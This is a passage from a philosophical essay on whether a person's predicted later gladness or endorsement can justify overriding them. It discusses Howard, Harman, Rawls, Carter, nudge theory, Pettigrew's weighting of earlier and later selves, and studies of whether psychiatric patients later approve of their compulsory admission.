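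Howard calls the simplest principle behind this reasoning Predictive Glad. If I can predict that you will be glad I did something, doing it now is a morally permissible way to treat you. This principle fails, since you might be glad only because you are badly informed or irrational. Full Predictive Glad adds that your gladness must be reasonable and that you must know enough about your situation. She then builds a stricter version from Dworkin's wager on the child's later agreement. Under Future Endorsement, I must be able to predict that you will reasonably endorse the decision itself, even if you don't or can't endorse it now. A happy result wouldn't be enough, so the father at the slot machines could not rely on his son's delight.

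Future Endorsement ties parents' decisions to the child's own attitudes instead of a theory of the good life, which helps when people reasonably disagree about what a good life is. It doesn't require parents to imagine a life they have never led, because hearing parents can ask deaf adults how they feel about theirs. It also lets parents choose something short of the best for the child. Howard describes a deaf single mother who decides that an implant might benefit her son most but isn't the best decision for her, because doctors advise raising implanted children in spoken language and she has good reasons to use sign language at home. If he will reasonably endorse her choice to decline the implant, she may be entitled to make it.

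Howard nevertheless rejects all three principles as sufficient justifications. Parents' decisions help to produce the values they predict their child will have. John Rawls had raised a similar worry about a psychiatrist who changes a patient's convictions and then earns the patient's approval. Howard doesn't think that shaping someone's values always undermines their later approval. For example, a woman who loves music only because her mother made her practise can still give good reasons for loving it.

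### The clown's legs

The journalist A. J. Liebling told a story, supposedly true, about one of the last of the Fratellini, a family of circus clowns. As an old man, he appeared on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of doing that.

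Howard imagines the father arguing that clowning is the finest profession in the world and that a real clown has to walk like one. The father is glad that his own father broke his legs, so he predicts that his son will be glad too. The prediction came true. The son seems to have endorsed the decision as well as its result, and he knew from experience what it was like to be a lame clown. The father had evidence about how such boys turn out, but hardly anyone would say that he was justified.

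To explain what is wrong with relying on the son's blessing, Howard turns to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable to ask why a society should be guided by what people want if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never have them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify withholding them. Elster calls wants formed in this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. Asking the fox to be honest therefore wouldn't help, because he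 already believes what he says.

Some philosophers call a preference adaptive only if it is a preference for something bad. Howard prefers Elster's account, on which it depends on how the preference arose. This lets her criticise the Fratellini father without telling him that clowning is a poor life or that it is worse to walk comically, both of which he would deny. Whatever his values, he has to admit that breaking the boy's legs will leave the boy far fewer lives to choose from, since he is trading those options for excellence as a clown. So he should expect that the boy may come to accept the only life left to him, and he can't tell that apart from real appreciation. He can't justify breaking the boy's legs by an approval that might be only coping.

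Someone could likewise argue that Stevie, having no alternative, might persuade himself that he is glad to be deaf. Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably reject this explanation. Many philosophers of disability hold that at least some disabilities are differences rather than defects. On this view, deafness makes some goals harder but not impossible to reach, and the difficulty comes largely from how hearing people have arranged things. If the mother believes this, and her deaf friends seem to lead the lives they want, she has little reason to expect that Stevie's gladness will be a way of coping.

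The contrast is less sharp than Howard needs. Unlike the mother, the father meant to narrow his child's life, but a parent's intentions don't determine how many options the child has left. A boy with a comical walk could still become a lawyer. And because implants work best when surgeons fit them before the age of three, refusing one also closes off options. Howard concedes that her summary of the disability literature is too simple, and says that she needs only the weak claim that the mother's view is reasonable. Her argument also leaves out the most obvious objection to the father, that he broke a child's legs. She mentions the injury only in a note, as a true and important difference between the cases but not the most interesting one.

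Adaptive preferences also differ from the attachments that Harman describes. Calling the old clown's gladness adaptive means doubting that it reflects what he would value if he had a real choice. Harman doesn't doubt the young mother's gladness, and she says she doesn't regard a deaf person's preference for his own life as misguided. She objects only to what other people infer from these attitudes. A critic of "you'll thank me later" can therefore accept that the thanks are sincere and reasonable and still deny that they support the decision.

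### Comparing the futures

Howard thinks the father and both versions of Stevie's mother, the one who refuses the implant and the one who accepts it, make the same mistake. Each asks how the child will feel about one course of action but not how he would have felt about the other. Howard's replacement principle, Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret, requires asking both. Someone deciding for another person is justified in acting if she can reasonably predict that the person will reasonably be glad she acted, and reasonably conjecture that the person would reasonably have regretted her not acting.

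Suppose a ten-year-old girl wants to give up the piano. Her mother can override her and make her continue, or let her stop. At thirty, the girl will either be glad of what her mother did or be sorry, meaning she would prefer that her mother had done the opposite. There are four possible patterns.

| | She would be glad if her mother let her stop | She would be sorry if her mother let her stop |
|---|---|---|
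| She would be glad if her mother made her go on | Glad either way: no guidance | Favours making her go on |
| She would be sorry if her mother made her go on | Favours letting her stop | Sorry either way: no guidance |

A mother who says "you'll be glad I made you" has shown at most that her daughter will be glad if she continues. If the daughter would also have been glad to stop, perhaps because she would have taken up football and loved it, the prediction gives her mother no reason to prefer either course. Her later feelings favour overriding her wish to stop only if she would be glad to have continued and would regret having stopped.

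Stevie is in the top left, since he would probably be glad of an implant if he had one and glad to be deaf if he didn't. Howard's example for the bottom right is Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. She warns against concluding from a tie that both options are fine. Some deaf advocates agree that Stevie would reasonably be glad either way but still think an implant would do him a disservice. So his mother has to keep deliberating on other grounds.

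When a person would be glad of either choice, asking which would make them gladder is a poor way to decide. Harman has a good example of this. Mary has four children, is barely making ends meet, and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied that she was sensible. Comparing intensities would imply that she should have the child. Howard also rejects this comparison, because the decision helps to form the values by which the person will later judge it.

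The old clown doesn't fit neatly into the table, because his father could predict gladness either way. As Howard notes, this means the new principle doesn't strictly apply. She disqualifies the gladness that might be adaptive and counts the other, so the boy's likely gladness at having sound legs justifies leaving them alone. The table can therefore include only attitudes already judged to count, and much of the argument depends on how that is judged.

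Dworkin's seat-belt driver raises another difficulty. He may well regret his accident if nobody makes him wear a belt, and regret the compulsion if the law does. But Howard counts only attitudes that rest on adequate knowledge, and a driver who knew that the belt had saved him would presumably be glad of it. People whom an override has protected often never find out, though. The principle then depends on what they would think if they knew what would have happened without the override, which may be quite different from anything they ever say.

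No one lives through both futures, so the regret is always a conjecture, as the principle's name implies. The doctors in the opening case could ask their patient how she feels about having been in hospital. To learn how she would have felt if they had let her go home, they would need to hear from people in a similar state whom other doctors released.

Harman considered nearly the same principle for a person's own choices, that one should do what one would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. Howard reports that she rejected it, but she left the matter open. She worried that there might be an opposite of love, some reasonable aversion that makes a person regret a choice that was right and worked out for the best. If so, a person might be glad of a bad override because she had grown attached to its results, and sorry if left alone, even though being left alone was better for her.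 Harman looked for a convincing case but found none. She considered choosing to undergo torture, but when that was for the best, as when it saved one's child, regretting it no longer seemed reasonable.

### Whether gladness alone is any reason

Harman and Howard agree that predicted gladness proves nothing by itself. They disagree about whether it is any evidence about whether to act when someone has no other relevant information. Harman thinks that it is, and that a person may rely on it unless she can see a defeater. Howard denies that it is even a defeasible reason to think that one should act, or that one may.

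Howard argues that the example of the paper persuades us only because we assume that the writer would regret choosing the film. If the alternative were an evening with an old friend, she would be glad of whichever she chose. Neither choice would transform her, and no special attachment is involved, so none of the listed defeaters seems to apply, but her gladness still doesn't show which choice is better.

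Harman could reply that a weak reason is still a reason. If people are somewhat less likely to be glad of their bad decisions than of their good ones, then a prediction that they will be glad of a decision is some evidence that it is a good one, even if it can't show which of two good evenings would be better. This seems right, but it supports her only where gladness varies with the quality of the decision. In the cases that matter most, such as decisions about children and whole ways of life, she argues that people would be glad of the worse choice too.

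The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. After arguing that Stevie's gladness probably wouldn't be adaptive, Howard allows that it gives his mother a reason, though not a decisive one, to think that refusing the implant is permissible. So a single prediction can count for something once one has checked where the gladness would come from. The remaining dispute is largely about who has to do the checking. Harman lets the reasoner proceed until a defeater becomes apparent, while Howard requires the person making the decision to show first that the gladness is evidence of something further. Harman's rule is sensible for one's own evening at home, since a mistake does little harm and falls on the person who made it. Howard's is safer for overrides, because the person making the prediction also wants permission, and somebody else will bear the consequences.

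Harman and Howard also disagree about gladness that comes from the person having changed. Harman thinks the reasoning fails in such cases. Howard objects that this makes it useless for most parental decisions, such as those about piano lessons, camping trips or throwing out a tattered security blanket. Howard's own principle allows such gladness to count, as long as the person would have regretted the alternative.

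### Adults who refuse

Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside whether the person deciding has the authority to decide. When a competent adult has refused, that authority is exactly what is in dispute. Sun's patient, for example, loved the cosmetic work on his nose that he had refused. Suppose he would also have been sorry if the surgeon had obeyed him and then shown him a picture of the nose he could have had. His attitudes would then fit the one pattern that favours overriding him. Yet the surgeon still seems to have wronged him, because the pattern is evidence about what suits him, and he had not given her the decision.

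Others think that predictable changes of mind can count against an adult's refusal. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, considers a young person who would accept great losses in old age for minor gains in youth. She understands the trade, but her values will probably change as she ages, leaving her with a bargain she no longer accepts. Davies argues that when such a shift is predictable, three familiar objections to paternalism become much weaker: that it is arrogant about what other people value, that it makes their lives worse and that it disrespects them. He thinks this creates a presumption in favour of stopping her, though other considerations might override it. He extends the presumption to some cases where the change is only a risk but the harm would be severe.

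His example avoids several of the difficulties above. The young woman will grow old whether or not anyone interferes, so the intervention doesn't create the values by which she later approves of it. Her poverty would be enough to explain her regret at seventy, without appeal to attachment or coping. She would probably be glad if someone had stopped her and sorry if nobody had. But at thirty and forty she may bitterly resent having had to save. The table includes only one later judge, and Husak's question about which of a person's later opinions should decide the matter applies to her as much as to the boy who wanted only ice cream.

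Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, takes nearly the opposite view of changes that other people impose. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi had argued that people have a right to make transformative choices, such as having a child, and so to discover who they will become. Silver adds a right to decline them, which protects the self that a person has already made through her past choices. In his example, Samuel is seventeen and has enough credits to skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to skip the year, even if that were the smarter decision and would make him happier in the end.

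If such a right exists, a correct prediction of gladness does not remove it, since Silver stipulates that Samuel would be better off. The right would cover only overrides that change a person's core values, and a few days in hospital often won't. Silver also accepts that newly autonomous people have a weaker claim, because they have had less time to make themselves who they are. That makes a seventeen-year-old an awkward example. The right would give little protection to a girl of ten who hates the piano and far more to a woman of fifty, even if everyone who knew the woman could see that she would be glad of the change.

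## When the intervention changes the person who judges it

When a patient thanks her doctors for a treatment, the treatment may have changed how she judges it. This is harmless if it only taught her something, but it is a serious problem if it gave her the opinions by which she now assesses it. John Rawls noticed this problem when he wrote about paternalism, and because of it he did not treat later acceptance as enough to justify paternalism.

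### Rawls's converts

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He assumes that they are rational and can run their own lives, but know that their reason might be undeveloped, as a child's is, or impaired by injury or mental disturbance. So he thinks they would insure themselves by authorizing others to act for them, and even to override their wishes, but only while they can't look after their own good.

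Anyone who acts on this authority should follow the other person's settled preferences, as far as these aren't irrational. If those preferences are unknown, the decision-maker should secure what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberty and income, which people want whatever else they want. The decision-maker must also be able to argue that the other person, once their reason has developed or recovered, will accept the decision and agree that it was best for them.

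Rawls then denies that such acceptance is sufficient. He imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Some psychological process can convert each to the other's view, and somebody imposes it on them against their wishes. Eventually both conscientiously accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not do this to them, even if nobody could rationally fault the beliefs they end up with.

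The example is more telling because the conversions go both ways. If someone had converted only an atheist to Catholicism, a Catholic might say that the man had come to see the truth. But here a Catholic has also become an atheist, so one of the two must have moved away from the truth, yet both are content. If someone then converted them back, they would presumably accept that too. So if their acceptance were enough to justify the conversions, it would also justify reversing them.

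Rawls therefore adds two conditions. First, the person's reason and will must evidently have failed or be absent. Second, the intervention must be guided by the principles of justice and by what others know of the person's more permanent aims and preferences, or else by the account of primary goods. The converts' case meets neither condition, since they were of sound mind and their old beliefs were presumably among their most lasting commitments. Both conditions depend on facts from before the intervention, so the intervention can't bring them about. Without them, Rawls thought, paternalism would license "assaults on one's convictions and character" by anyone who could expect consent later.

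The woman in the opening case might meet both. Suppose she couldn't understand what the doctors were telling her on the night she came in, and that for years she had taken her medicine willingly and told her sister how much she dreaded another breakdown. Her doctors could then defend themselves without appealing to anything she said a month later. This would be harder if she had been ill since she was fifteen and had never formed a settled adult view of her illness. They would have no earlier aims to consult and would have to rely on what nearly everybody wants.

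### "Because I administered the treatment"

In Howard's version of Rawls's case, a psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up a philosophical belief. He says he may do this because she will be glad he did, but the only reason he can give for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. His justification therefore relies on approval that the treatment itself produces.

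The psychiatrist's argument isn't quite circular, because the patient's approval could justify the treatment even if the treatment caused it. But he needs to say something in favour of the treatment, and so far he has only described its effects on her opinions. As Howard puts it, "Causal stories are not justifying." If the treatment alone explains why the patient is glad, the psychiatrist could defend implanting any belief in the same way.

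Howard nevertheless thinks that Rawls dismisses this kind of justification too quickly, because much depends on how the treatment leads to the approval. If the treatment simply implants the approval, the approval adds nothing to the justification. But the patient might come to have good reasons of her own for the values the treatment gave her, just as the woman whose mother made her practise can give good reasons for loving music. Everyone's values have causes, such as their upbringing, circumstances and bodies. Parents also shape their children's values without asking them, and nobody thinks this makes all education wrong.

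Howard is right that a value isn't discredited by having a cause, but this only partly answers Rawls, because his converts accept their new beliefs conscientiously. The new Catholic may pray, read Aquinas and argue well for his faith, so he has reasons of his own in the sense Howard cares about. It was still wrong to convert him. His arguments may show that Catholicism is reasonable to believe, but not that anyone was entitled to take away his earlier beliefs. Howard's examples mostly concern children, who seldom have settled convictions for a parent to displace. She also agrees with Rawls that a prediction of later endorsement can't justify a decision by itself.

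### Carter's exclusions

The philosopher Rosemary Carter tried to deal with such cases by restricting which approval counts. Her paper *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) was the first to work out in detail an idea that Dworkin had only suggested, and she went further than he did. She argued that a consent-based condition is both necessary and sufficient to justify paternalism. The person may consent explicitly, before or after the intervention. In the wording that Van De Veer cites, it is also enough if the person is afterwards disposed to consent when asked, or on receiving some relevant information. So a man whom a stranger drags back from an unsafe bridge, and who walks off furious, may count as consenting if he would forgive the stranger on learning that the bridge was about to collapse.

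Carter discussed a version of Rawls's conversion case and didn't want her theory to permit the conversion. She therefore excluded approval that the intervention produces or that comes from distortion, so the converts' acceptance would not count, however sincere it was.

It is hard to exclude the converts without excluding almost everybody, because most successful interventions help cause the approval that follows them. The man at the bridge approves because the stranger stopped him and he lived to hear about the damage. If Carter's exclusion covered all approval that an intervention causes, it would cover his, so it has to apply only to approval caused in the wrong way.

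Chwang tries to identify the wrong way to produce consent. Holding a man back from a bridge doesn't interfere with his reasoning, so whether he later consents still depends on it. Brainwashing gets consent by bypassing his reasoning. Chwang adds that brainwashing would also spoil consent given beforehand, so the problem is not specific to later consent. Where brainwashing has reversed someone's opinion, he thinks the earlier opinion should surely count for more. But he admits that this doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who never held a different opinion. Their case depends on which causes of approval are acceptable, and Chwang leaves that unsettled.

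Many medical cases fall between the bridge case and the brainwashing case. An antipsychotic drug can change a patient's beliefs without giving her new evidence or persuading her. Her doctors may say that it removed a distortion, because she can now see that the neighbours were never poisoning her food. A critic may say that it dulled her until she no longer had the energy to object. We can't use Carter's exclusion to decide between them unless we already know which state of mind was distorted. Someone who knows that the patient's refusal was distorted and that her judgment is now sound already has a good argument for the treatment, and needs her approval much less.

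There may still be indirect signs. If the drug had merely made the woman in the opening case compliant, we might expect her to agree with her doctors about everything. But she came to agree that she had needed hospital while still complaining that she'd had little chance to say what she wanted, which suggests she was thinking about the two questions separately. This is weak evidence, because she might have picked up the belief about her illness from everyone around her without examining it.

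### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists and lawyers met the same difficulty in a much milder form. *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, recommends "nudges", which influence people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, or a cafeteria might put the fruit where people see it first. A nudge is usually not an override, because a person who has already chosen the cake can still have it. Thaler and Sunstein accept that nudging is paternalistic, but they say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

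This standard leaves open whether people should judge a nudge before or after it happens. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, addresses this by sorting cases into three groups. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease and means to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is very glad to get. His judgment would be the same before or after the nudge.

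People in the second group have self-control problems. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and can't stop. When the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he finds them unbearable, quits, and is glad. He already wanted to quit, so the standard is again satisfied both before and after the intervention.

The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to problems like Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people on a website for small paid tasks, and 70 percent agreed that they had a self-control issue, while 22 percent disagreed. He calls the survey preliminary. He first told people that many others believe they have such an issue, which probably encouraged them to agree. A person can also admit to eating too much without wanting the government to do anything about it.

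The third group contains people who would be content whichever way they were nudged, or whose preferences come from the nudge. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have preferred that. Thomas, who is seriously ill, can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead.

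Sunstein concedes that Mary's employer can't use her judgment to decide which plan to choose, and that somebody has to ask directly which plan would be better for her. He still thinks the standard is useful, because it rules out nudges that people end up disliking. If a cafeteria moved the salad to the front and its customers hated the salad, the nudge would fail the standard.

That seems true of cafeterias, where the nudge is weak and people can still dislike the food it steers them toward. But the more an influence changes what people want, the more easily it passes the test of later approval. A perfectly effective one would always pass, because everyone would end up approving of the result. Sunstein sees the danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero finally loves Big Brother.

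Mary's employer has an excuse that the person who converts Rawls's Catholic lacks. An employer that offers health insurance has to arrange enrolment somehow, and any arrangement may influence what Mary comes to prefer. The Catholic's beliefs would have stayed the same if everyone had left him alone. So Mary can't object to the default just because it produced her preference, as long as her employer had some other good reason for choosing it.

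Sunstein later took up more serious choices with the philosopher L. A. Paul, known for her work on transformative experiences, which change people's values in ways they can't fully foresee. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think asking directly about welfare might settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the goods of such different lives can be measured on one scale.

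### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a method for decisions of this kind, which he later applied to nudges. He takes the value that each of a person's earlier and later selves gives to an outcome, weights it by how much that self should count, and adds up the results.

Suppose a government enrols school leavers in a year of community service unless they opt out. Nina, who is eighteen, would rather start work, but like many of her friends she won't get round to filling in the form. On a scale from 0 to 10, she now rates the year of service 2 and going straight to work 6. Doing the service would change what she cares about. At thirty she would be content either way, rating the life that followed 9 if she had done the service and 7 if she had gone straight to work.

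Let *w* be the weight on Nina at eighteen, and 1 − *w* the weight on Nina at thirty. The service is then worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*, and going to work is worth 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*. The two are equal when *w* is one third.

| Weight on Nina at eighteen | Year of service | Going to work | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | Service |
| 1/4 | 7.25 | 6.75 | Service |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Neither |
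| 1/2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Work |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Work |

Nina and the service are the same in every row, so the government's answer depends entirely on the weights. It could argue for a low *w* because she will live with the consequences for decades, or for a high one because it is her decision and she is eighteen now. The method shows how much weight each side needs, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The extreme rows are familiar positions. The government either gives Nina at eighteen no weight, comparing only how pleased she would be in each future and ignoring what she wants now, or gives her all the weight and ignores her later approval.

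The method also requires that a number mean the same thing whichever self gives it. Perhaps a year of service makes people effusive, so that Nina's 9 expresses only as much satisfaction as a 7 would have if she had gone to work. Correcting for this reduces the value of the service to 7 − 5*w*, which is below 7 − *w* at every weight above zero, so the service no longer has the higher value in any row. Paul and Sunstein's doubts about a common scale therefore matter here too.

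The method gives Nina at eighteen some protection that asking only afterwards would not, but how much depends on the scale. If the scale stops at 10 and the weights are equal, nothing the service did to her could make it score higher than work, because even a 10 at thirty would bring it only to 6, against 6.5 for work. If the scale has no ceiling, a process that left her so ecstatic that she gave her new life a 20 would bring the service to 11. Enough later satisfaction would then outweigh her refusal unless her judgment at eighteen had all the weight. Rawls's conditions don't have this weakness, because someone of sound mind can't lose their protection by being made happier.

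### Standards that don't wait for approval

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object that approval after the event authorizes planners to manipulate people for their own good. They are responding to an earlier version of Paul and Sunstein's work, in which, as they read it, a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged later agree to it. They argue that planners could then intervene where people had made no mistake, and take the change in behaviour as proof that they had.

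Their example is a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias. Its proponents say large plates create a visual illusion that leads people to take more than they want and waste the excess, and that customers are just as satisfied with small ones. But other researchers think people judge from a plate's size how much it is proper to eat. If so, customers may take less from small plates because they don't want to look greedy, not because an illusion has been corrected. Their satisfaction is compatible with either explanation.

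Fabian and Dold would rely instead on what they call agentic preferences. These are fairly stable preferences people form by trying to become who they want to be and noticing how it feels. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut may find that she loves her astrochemistry course but keeps skipping the gym. If skipping it doesn't upset her, she may learn that research on the ground would suit her better. A planner who helps her act on preferences she formed this way didn't create them. But the proposal is least useful for choices people make only once, such as whether to have a first child, because they can't learn by trial and error.

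Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that approval should not be the standard. He notes that Sunstein himself calls people's own judgments a good but imperfect test of whether nudges increase their welfare. If so, approval is only evidence of a benefit, and Hausman thinks it can be poor evidence. Employees enrolled in a pension plan probably won't know for decades whether it was good for them. If they say now that they are better off, they may only be reconciling themselves to what happened, and might have been just as satisfied if they had not been enrolled.

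Hausman proposes replacing later approval with rules of thumb about what is good for people in general. A cafeteria manager can't know whether fruit would be better than chocolate mousse for a particular customer. But he knows that fruit is healthier, that it is good to be healthier, and that eating mousse has no generally important advantage over eating fruit. Hausman thinks this is enough to justify putting the fruit in front, whatever the customers say later. He admits that Thaler and Sunstein won't like this, since they wanted to avoid telling anyone what a good choice is.

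His proposal escapes the circularity, because a nudge can't make fruit healthier by making people fond of it. But it no longer leaves the verdict to the person concerned, which was what made later approval attractive. This matters little when hardly anybody disputes the rule, but much more in choices such as the cochlear implant, where people disagree about exactly the generalization that a planner would need. Hausman's rules also won't help anyone decide whether Rawls's Catholic would be better off as an atheist.

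He calls such rules a questionable basis for coercion, and relies on them for nudges because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. A patient held overnight in hospital can't choose to leave, so it isn't enough for her doctor to know that most people in her condition do better there. The doctor also needs reason to think that she will do better, and that she is in no state to decide for herself.

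## What patients say after compulsory psychiatric treatment

Stone's test for commitment didn't require actual patients to be thankful afterwards. But doctors who say "you'll thank me later" are making a prediction, and researchers in more than a dozen countries have checked it since the early 1980s by asking former patients. Many patients do come to approve of their treatment, though the proportion varies widely between studies, and it isn't clear how much the treatment had to do with their approval.

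### The first tests

In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues describe two earlier studies of whether patients change their minds. In one, John Kane and colleagues (1983) interviewed 75 involuntary patients after admission. They picked out 35 who strongly objected to at least one aspect of their commitment, and interviewed them again before discharge. At both interviews they asked, among other things, "Should you have been committed?" The answers were significantly more favourable the second time.

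Kane and his colleagues warned that this might not be a real change. A patient's answers on a given day depend partly on passing things, such as a bad night or a quarrel with a nurse. Researchers who choose the patients with the most hostile answers will therefore pick some who were merely having a bad day, and who will tend to give milder answers next time whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the other 40 patients might have grown more hostile over the same period, but nobody interviewed them again.

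Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and saw 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that the hospital would do them any good. Fifteen of these, about two in five, now thought it had helped. The patients who changed their minds were younger than those who didn't, had diagnoses of schizophrenia or a mood disorder, and had improved in their assessors' judgment. Beck and Golowka concluded that hospitals should consider compulsion only for major mental illness, and only where they can offer high-quality treatment, which is close to Stone's condition about decent institutions. They also admitted that they had inadvertently been more likely to re-interview patients who did well, so the true proportion may be lower than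 two in five.

Between 1992 and 1994, Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, 293 of them voluntary and 140 involuntary, and interviewed about 270 of them again after discharge. Of the patients interviewed twice, 64 had at first said that they didn't need to be in hospital, and 33 of these later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had at first accepted the need later denied it.

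The researchers followed up everyone they could find, not only the objectors, so these numbers are a fairly good check for regression to the mean. If patients had simply been wavering, with no overall shift in opinion, about as many should have moved from yes to no as from no to yes. So wavering might explain about 9 of the 33 changes, but probably not all.

The 33 out of 64 figure is still misleading evidence for the thank-you theory. The review *Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) reports that about half of the patients who at first denied needing hospital later acknowledged the need. But 41 percent of those who denied it at the first interview had gone in voluntarily, and the voluntary patients were more likely to change their minds. Among those whom doctors had committed, 61 percent still said afterwards that they hadn't needed to be there. Patients who felt coerced at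 admission also changed their minds less often. Of the 45 who felt coerced, 20 came to accept the need for hospital, compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't feel coerced.

Gardner and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the change, including that former patients were in a better mood or found it easier to be generous once they were home. Either should have made them more generous about everything, but they described the threats, the fairness of the process and how seriously people had listened to them much as they had at admission, reporting slightly more coercion and less fairness. This also makes it unlikely that they were flattering the interviewers for fear of going back to hospital, since a frightened person would presumably have dropped the complaints first.

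The researchers found it harder to rule out that some patients had been undecided all along. A woman whose family is pressing her to go into hospital may say "definitely no" because any doubt she admits will count against her. A month later she can admit the doubt safely. Her stated opinion has changed, but she may have learned nothing from the treatment.

Some of the patients who kept saying they hadn't needed hospital may have been right. Gardner and colleagues had no way of identifying mistaken admissions. Patients who denied the need at admission had, on average, milder symptoms than those who accepted it. Among those who denied it, the patients who later changed their minds had been no more ill at admission than those who didn't. If the 61 percent includes people the doctors should have sent home, those people judged correctly, and even good treatment should not have changed their minds.

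### Europe, and the patients nobody could find

The largest body of evidence comes from a study of involuntary patients recruited across Europe between 2003 and 2005. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, reports on 2,326 patients in eleven countries. Interviewers saw them in the first week, and again one month and three months after admission. In the later interviews, they asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as approval.

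By that measure, 55 percent of patients approved after one month and 63 percent after three. Opinions at three months were quite polarised, with 24 percent giving the admission a 10 and 13 percent giving it a 0. Another 11 percent chose the exact middle, so the 37 percent who didn't approve had not all condemned the admission. About 27 percent thought it more wrong than right.

In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016) went back to the data from ten of the countries to see whether what happened on the ward affected patients' later approval. They looked at the use of seclusion (locking the patient alone in a room), restraint and forced medication during each patient's first four weeks. They defined forced medication as giving drugs against the patient's will by holding them down, or by strong psychological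 pressure from at least three members of staff. Among patients who were forcibly medicated, 57.7 percent approved of their admission three months later, compared with 64.6 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the country and for how ill the patients had been. They found no such effect for seclusion or restraint.

Most patients approved of their admission even after forced medication. A defender of compulsion could cite this, but the interviewers had asked about the admission, so the answers don't show whether patients approved of the medication. A man may rate his admission 8 out of 10 because he thinks the hospital was right to take him in, and still be furious that three nurses held him down for an injection.

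The larger difficulty is that a third of the patients never gave a later opinion. Interviewers saw 1,353 of the 2,030 patients in the ten countries at three months, and 847 of those approved. The true approval rate among all 2,030 could be anywhere from 41.7 percent, if all 677 missing patients disapproved, to 75.1 percent, if they all approved.

The same calculation is possible for an English study cited in *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues, 2022). Researchers recruited 778 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals and tried to see them again a year later. They reached 396, and only 40 percent of those thought their admission had been justified.

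| | Interviewed at the start | Interviewed later | Approving, among those interviewed later | If all the missing disapproved | If all the missing approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, three months | 2,030 | 1,353 | 63% | 42% | 75% |
| England, one year | 778 | 396 | 40% | 20% | 69% |

Neither extreme is at all likely. A more useful question is how different the missing patients would have to be for the conclusion to change. In the ten countries, a majority of the whole sample approved as long as at least a quarter of the missing patients did. That seems fairly likely, though not certain. Angry patients may well refuse another interview, but patients who have recovered and gone back to work are also hard to find. In England, 40 percent of the interviewed patients approved, so a majority of the whole sample would require approval from about 60 percent of the missing patients.

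These bounds cover only people who agreed to take part. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, about 48 percent of eligible patients consented. If so, the 2,030 came from some 4,200 eligible patients, and the bounds for all of them run from about 20 percent to 88 percent. Priebe and colleagues could compare participants with refusers only at the English site, where the two groups had similar ages, diagnoses and proportions of women. This is mildly reassuring, but age is a poor guide to whether a patient is angry with the hospital.

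### Patients who could decide again

One might reply that much of this evidence comes from the wrong people. If compulsion is justified because illness has taken away someone's ability to decide, then the opinion that matters is the one she forms after regaining it. Many patients in the European study may still have been ill when they called their admission right or wrong.

Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London tried to deal with this by testing patients' capacity, meaning their ability to make the particular decision about treatment. They identified 115 patients who lacked capacity on admission and re-interviewed 94 of them at discharge or after a month, whichever came sooner. They tested capacity again before asking for opinions. Of the 35 patients who had regained it, 29 (83 percent) said that doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf. This figure, which Shah and Basu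 cite, is among the highest in the literature.

The finding comes from only 35 people, 14 of whom had gone into hospital informally, without any legal order. Of the 21 whom doctors had detained, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them.

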